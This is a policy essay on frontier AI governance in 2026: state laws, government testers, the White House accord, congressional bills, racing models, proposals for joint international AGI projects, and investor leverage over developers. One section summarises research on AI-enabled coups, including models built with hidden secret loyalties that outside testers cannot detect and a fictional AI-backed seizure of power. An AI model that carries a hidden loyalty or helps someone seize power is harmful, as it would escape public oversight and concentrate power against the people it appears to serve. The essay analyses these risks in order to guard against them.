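The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes. Three per cent of its revenue for those months would be about $1 billion. An attorney general can still ask a court for stronger orders under general laws, as Bonta has done, but must win a lawsuit to get them.

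California also protects some whistleblowers. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to the public to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An OpenAI engineer who can't approach Apollo without the company finding out could go to the state, if both the job and the danger qualify. New York's act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law gives some protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

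State laws do not vary much so far, though companies complain of a patchwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus, in state bills and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### Government testers who depend on consent

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, both test frontier models. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. Both rely on developers for access, and neither has the legal power to block a release. Governments can also easily change the institutes' purpose. Both were called AI "safety" institutes until 2025, when the governments renamed them and shifted their emphasis towards national security.

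President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the final order allows 30 days, after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

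The government has been less restrained in practice. Mills reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing.

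If officials already delay models, companies face a form of licensing even without a licensing law, with no published test to pass and no procedure for appeal. People who distrust the government therefore have a good reason to want its powers set out in law. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal powers it was using and which agencies made the decisions, in a letter described in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

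A legal mandate would still need enough testers. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing by CAISI, without giving it the power to block models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that such a requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could test models itself faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

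### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

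1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the problems are fixed.

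The accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which the original text lacked. Each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also "aim" for its board committee to have met by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

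The accord offers one point for pledges: Musk and Zuckerberg promised outside auditors, who will be in place about three months after the signing if the two men keep to the dates. No federal law could have done that. But all four layers of oversight report inside the company, so an auditor who finds something alarming has no assured way to tell the public or the government. The final check is also weakest where one person controls the board, as at Meta and SpaceX.

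### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require larger developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and hire independent verifiers licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend a model, including its use inside the company. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill created, in a single line of its definitions, the official who would run nearly all of this.

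The main dispute was over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

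Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and two rival proposals followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three and find that none would override stronger state laws. Dropping preemption may have lost Republican votes, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on 16 October.

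| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who can stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The government, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's revision of the July bill; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, because no model can go on sale without its approval | Senator Adam Schiff's bill; not passed |
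| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Leaked; Anthropic has promised changes |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties by doing something unintended. But apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force.

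Anthropic's draft is the weakest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators who need no licence will compete to offer the least bothersome audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a court that owed no deference to it or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but would not be required to consider the harm of releasing it. The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim praises its rules on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

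The draft retreated from Anthropic's June position that state rules should stay in place until Congress passed something at least as strict. Amodei moved back towards strict regulation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. The plan would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

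None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bills that have not passed also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump can veto what they pass.

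### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups.

Binding law could favour the companies that already lead in AI. Lawyers, audits and safety reports cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they take up more of a small company's budget. A regulator also needs experts, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If those people help write the test for a licence, the test may favour their employers' models and methods. A compulsory wait between models could also protect whichever company is ahead when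 the rule takes effect.

Amodei replied in 2025 that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar point. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July version, told Ripon Advance that it targeted only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced systems. A law that burdens Anthropic but not start-ups would be a poor way for Anthropic to damage them. The reply works less well for MONITOR's licences, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would need approval from a regulator that had so far dealt only with its rivals.

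Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence of capture than the plan Sacks attacked. The draft would have replaced state laws with a system in which evaluators certify themselves and the government has to sue to stop a model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. That worry is understandable given how the administration has treated the company, but it's a poor basis for a national law.

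Voluntary rules are also open to capture. If capture means that the regulated companies write the rules, the accord is captured from the start, because the companies meet to set their own standards. Each company also hires its own auditor.

### A dangerous discovery a week before release

Suppose that in February 2027 a large American developer is a week from releasing a model in America and Europe. Its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

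In California the developer doesn't have to report the discovery as an incident, because nothing has happened yet. It must follow its own framework, and if the framework calls for better safeguards before release, releasing the model without them could bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the developer could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could then release the model with an honest summary of the danger. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply either, and Illinois's auditors don't start until 2028. An employee who works on such risks could warn California's attorney general, who would have a week to find grounds for a court order.

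The EU requires frontier AI developers to reduce the risks from their models, and those that signed its code of practice must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, but the Commission can restrict or recall it afterwards. A developer might instead release its model in America first.

Under the accord, the internal team and the auditor should tell the board committee, which should make sure someone fixes the problem. If the directors let the release go ahead, they break a promise to Trump. Officials might already know about the danger if the developer has given them the model under the executive order, and they could ask for a delay. Judging by what happened with GPT-5.6, the developer would probably agree.

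The bills would change who decides. Under MONITOR, the developer could not launch the model until the regulator approved it. FRONTIER would let the government block the launch, and in the July version an order could also cover use inside the company. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to court, with a week to prepare a detailed technical case. Once fully in force, the SAFE AI Act would have required government evaluators to test the model before the developer's own staff could use it, so they might have found the problem months earlier.

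## The case for joint development, and the case for rival developers

Even the strictest bill before Congress would leave developers racing one another. Advocates of joint development think the race is the problem, and that developers would gain nothing by hurrying if they built the most dangerous systems together. Critics reply that a joint project would give a few people control of an extremely powerful technology, with no competitor to check them.

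### Why a race rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about racing into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
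3. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

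Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all n teams settle on a safety level of µ / (e × n), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, and each starts with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, although both teams would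 do twice as well on average if both chose complete safety.

The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
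| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and the enmity between teams (e) is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

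This result is a problem for people who want developers to publish more about what their models can do, but it concerns only capabilities. If rivals could see one another's precautions, they might agree on a higher level of precaution and keep to it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, as well as building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut its precautions.

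The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e, and the model assumes that a team can choose complete safety, which no real developer knows how to achieve. The model does show that a race can end badly even when the teams are neither reckless nor stupid.

### A promise to step aside

The oldest of the main proposals is OpenAI's commitment, in its 2018 Charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the features meant to give the company the right incentives.

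The clause would remove a competitor from the race near the end, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is close enough and careful enough, and a company that is losing has a reason to decide that it isn't. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and the clause wouldn't stop a third company from racing.

It is unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The Euronews report is probably too strong, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the company's agreements with California and Delaware require it to follow the Charter. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report and explain how it has prepared to carry it out. Altman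 does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. After such a pause, OpenAI could go back to competing with its rivals.

Altman's more recent ideas also keep the companies separate. In July 2026 he proposed an international body that would oversee the laboratories and guard against "unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he and Greg Brockman called for the laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

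### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further and propose a treaty that would create a single laboratory, MAGIC, and make it illegal for anyone else to train advanced AI. America and China might lead the project, but every country could join. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and its most sensitive systems would be cut off from the internet. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

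MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and only then make them more powerful. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

Outside MAGIC, cloud companies would have to block any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Members would also control exports of advanced chips. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the limit would have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

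The proposal has no voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for a world monopoly. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development is safe, but they could easily disagree. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would ever accept the ban, which today would stop every frontier developer from training its next model.

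### CERN and Intelsat

Many people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, prefer to compare a joint project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, he answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came close.

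The label "CERN for AI" has become rather vague. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it. Some of these would only test models or give Europe more computing power. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Brundage lists several choices such a project depends on, including whether it replaces existing developers or works alongside them.

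The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European version. The founding members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would check the project's work against its goals, but the member countries would have the final say. The project might give Europe its own developer, but without America or China it would also add a competitor to the AI race.

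The most detailed recent plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. When Intelsat began in 1964, America had 60.1% of the votes, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5%, which usually meant winning over some Europeans. The network reached every continent by 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped America's share at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes this as proof that countries can build a strategic technology together. It also admits that AGI would have much more military importance than satellites did, so America might be less willing to share it.

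"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: America, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the models. The allies would have some bargaining power, because America would need their money and some of them control equipment that its chip supply depends on.

America would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. America could therefore win ordinary votes on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

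The founders' agreement matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, America would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. If the rule counted only voting shares, America would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. It would still need five other founders to agree, but the plan's draft treaty omits that requirement. Forethought presents the plan as a rough first attempt, and this flaw would be easy to fix.

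| Proposal | Members | Votes | Who holds the models | Outside projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI and the project it assists | None specified | Left to each agreement | Unaffected |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | None specified | One secure laboratory, or fewer than ten linked ones | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations |
| CERN for AI, Centre for Future Generations | European countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | Member countries have final control | – | – |
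| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | By shares, with two-thirds rules for major decisions | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model; six of the nine must agree to unlock it | Need approval above 10²⁷ operations |

Countries that broke the Intelsat limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought also wants the project to train models perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone otherwise would, so that it has a big enough lead to slow down later. This would make AGI arrive sooner, even though the plan is meant to end a race. It works only if the project does slow down once it is ahead.

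### The case for rivals

Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. His worry could be right even though he runs a company that is trying to build AGI.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person. A leader could also build AI with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve the public while working for someone else.

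This could happen with several developers, but Davidson and colleagues think a single project makes it much more likely. Finding a secret loyalty takes expertise close to that of the people who hid it. Rival developers have such expertise, but if one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would. The project could use its own AI to check its models, but that AI might share the loyalty. A monopoly also has no competitors to push it into selling its best models, so a few people could keep them for themselves. The government and army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every system they use.

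Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional American project in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he has the AI hide a loyalty to him in every later system. Outside testers are too far behind to find it. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House. He doesn't start out wanting to rule the country, and a background check would probably not have flagged him.

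A single project's lead could also grow very quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI software would make three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become, in effect, a world government.

Rivals are useful even if everyone in charge is honest. If there is only one project and it chooses the wrong way to make AI safe, nobody is trying a different one. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that competitors have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

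A merger of only the Western developers might also make the race with China worse, because China could respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. In the race model, if five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own, and stays at 67% when every team knows every capability. In some conditions, extra rivals make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 10 and e is 1, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two.

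Forethought's 2024 analysis concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

### Replies

Supporters of a joint project can answer that the rivals may not last. Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, and the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind. A government might also take over the leading developers in an emergency. The world would then have a single project anyway, with no agreed rules for it. Davidson and colleagues themselves expect the number of frontier projects to shrink. That hasn't happened yet, but by the time it did, it might be too late to negotiate rules.

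They can also reply that Reeves ran a national project, whereas Forethought's 2026 plan would spread the data centres across several countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and no country could unlock the encrypted models alone. Countries that fear one another have good reason to insist on such protections, but nobody in a comparable position would insist on them at a private company.

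Critics doubt that the protections would survive, because a joint project's checks work only as long as people obey them, whereas competition can restrain even a developer that has promised nothing. Forethought asked in 2024 what would stop a project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". The 2026 plan doesn't fully solve this problem, since half the computers would be on American soil and a company would have to run the unlocked models to improve them.

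As a compromise, the joint project could build the models and many companies could adapt and sell them. This would spread access widely and limit the project's commercial power, but it wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that the project had built into the original model.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an accident or the concentration of power is the worse danger. The race model counts only disasters that nobody wants. It treats every working AI as a success, whatever the winner does with it, although the losers value a rival's success less than their own. If making AI safe turns out to be very hard, a few extra months without a race could justify accepting a great deal of concentrated power. If it is fairly easy, the people who control the AI become the bigger danger, and having rival developers looks much better.

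### Conditions for a joint project

Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, but they also set out how to make a central project safer. Their safeguards overlap with the 2026 Intelsat plan. Together with what the race argument requires, they suggest conditions that both sides might accept:

1. Governments have good reason to think that regulating separate developers would not be enough.
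2. Every developer that could otherwise win the race joins the project or accepts binding limits, including those in China.
3. Members stop outside projects from training models above an agreed limit, which inspectors must be able to check, and leave weaker and narrower systems alone.
4. The project stops increasing its models' abilities whenever they fail agreed safety tests.
5. No country, company or person can copy, change or use the most powerful models alone, and no member has enough votes to make major decisions by itself.
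6. Legislatures, courts and allied governments oversee the project, and its senior managers can't make the most important decisions alone.
7. Written rules forbid anyone to use the models for personal or party advantage, and the models refuse illegal orders.
8. Independent auditors can examine the models, the training data and the code for secret loyalties, using AI about as capable as the project's own.
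9. Several organisations sell access to the models, and countries outside the project share enough of the benefits that they have little reason to race or steal.
10. The founding agreement is temporary, as Intelsat's was, so that members have to renegotiate it by a fixed date. Forethought suggests five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

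## How much power investors and suppliers hold

The case for having rival developers assumes that each can make its own decisions. The companies that fund and supply them could limit this independence through votes or contractual rights, such as a licence to use a developer's models. A developer may also need a company's chips, cloud computing or credit so badly that it avoids conflict with that company.

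### Votes and board seats

Outside investors can do little with their votes at OpenAI and even less at Anthropic. The March 2026 funding round reduced Microsoft's stake in OpenAI from about 27% to about 23%, under the same assumption Not For Private Gain used to estimate the Foundation's stake. Microsoft can join other shareholders in removing a few directors, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. After investors helped Altman return in November 2023, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

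Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which summarises the final prospectus. Both stakes consist entirely of non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic's registration statement explains that these shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unconnected buyer, so Amazon could sell votes that it can't use itself. The founders would still keep their fixed majority of the general vote.

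Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting all of them would give it a much larger stake, 23.6%. A contract bars conversions that would take Amazon above 12%, although Amazon can waive this limit. Its stake is already above 12%, so the limit presumably uses a different count of shares. Even the larger stake would carry no general vote.

### A developer with one owner

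Alphabet holds all the voting power at Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, agreed to sell on condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership, and there is no public evidence that the board ever constrained anything.

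DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. DeepMind had little bargaining power. In 2019 it lost £477 million and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt, and its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

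The founders had also reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their work for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, so he may have changed his mind rather than been overruled. But he had no vote that could have stopped the change if he had objected.

### What investors could ask of OpenAI

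Microsoft's power over OpenAI has come mainly from contracts. It invested $1 billion in 2019, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained rights to use its technology. But those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's own board could declare that the company had reached it.

The October 2025 terms took that decision away from the board. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first. Its rights to models and products last until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI sooner. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its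 right to the first chance at supplying OpenAI's new computing.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

These arrangements limit OpenAI's ability to keep its technology from Microsoft, though they don't let Microsoft order OpenAI to release a model. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halted the release of a model that Microsoft already had a licence to use, it is unclear whether Microsoft would have to hold the model back too.

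Other investors used the terms of their funding to influence OpenAI's legal form, which is probably the best evidence that investors can change a frontier developer without outvoting anyone. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring two months before that deadline, and the change removed the caps on investors' profits.

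OpenAI has since found more backers. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon paid $15 billion at first and made the rest conditional. OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Each new backer can bring conditions, but OpenAI depends less on any one of them than it once did on Microsoft.

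### What Anthropic owes Amazon and Google

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares it bought alongside Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. These commitments are about six times what Amazon has invested and nearly four times what Google has.

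Anthropic must pay these minimums even if it doesn't use the computing. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The same is true of a $44.9 billion agreement with Microsoft, except for any capacity Microsoft never delivers.

Amazon has offered to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in steps of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. This rewards Anthropic for expanding with Amazon.

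Google's offer bears more directly on safety. Google still has up to $10 billion to provide, and it can defer money tied to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Holding back a dangerous model could make Anthropic miss a target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but outsiders can't judge how demanding they are because the published contracts leave them out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

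Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. They also let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's. When chips are scarce, a supplier can do a lot of damage without making a threat, just by filling another customer's order first.

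Contracts that are easy to leave have their own risks. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX under two agreements that should together cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that all of the SpaceX capacity could be gone by the end of May, before the longer-term capacity meant to replace it arrives.

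### Broadcom as supplier, lender and shareholder

A supplier can have many roles, as Broadcom does with Anthropic. Broadcom is an American chip company that helps Google design its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of it, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. When a rent payment falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later, so Broadcom never hands over cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so a note for $100 of rent would grow to about $109 after a year. The rate is 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, which would bring the debt to about $114. The notes are convertible, so Anthropic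 can repay some of this debt in shares.

Broadcom also needs financing. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was in talks with the investment firms Apollo Global Management and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and others. Lenders could therefore finance Broadcom, which would finance Anthropic's rent, and Anthropic would use the chips to earn the revenue that should eventually repay them all.

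Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It was one of seven technology companies that together bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Anthropic plans to spend some of the proceeds on computing, so part of Broadcom's $1 billion may well come back to it as rent.

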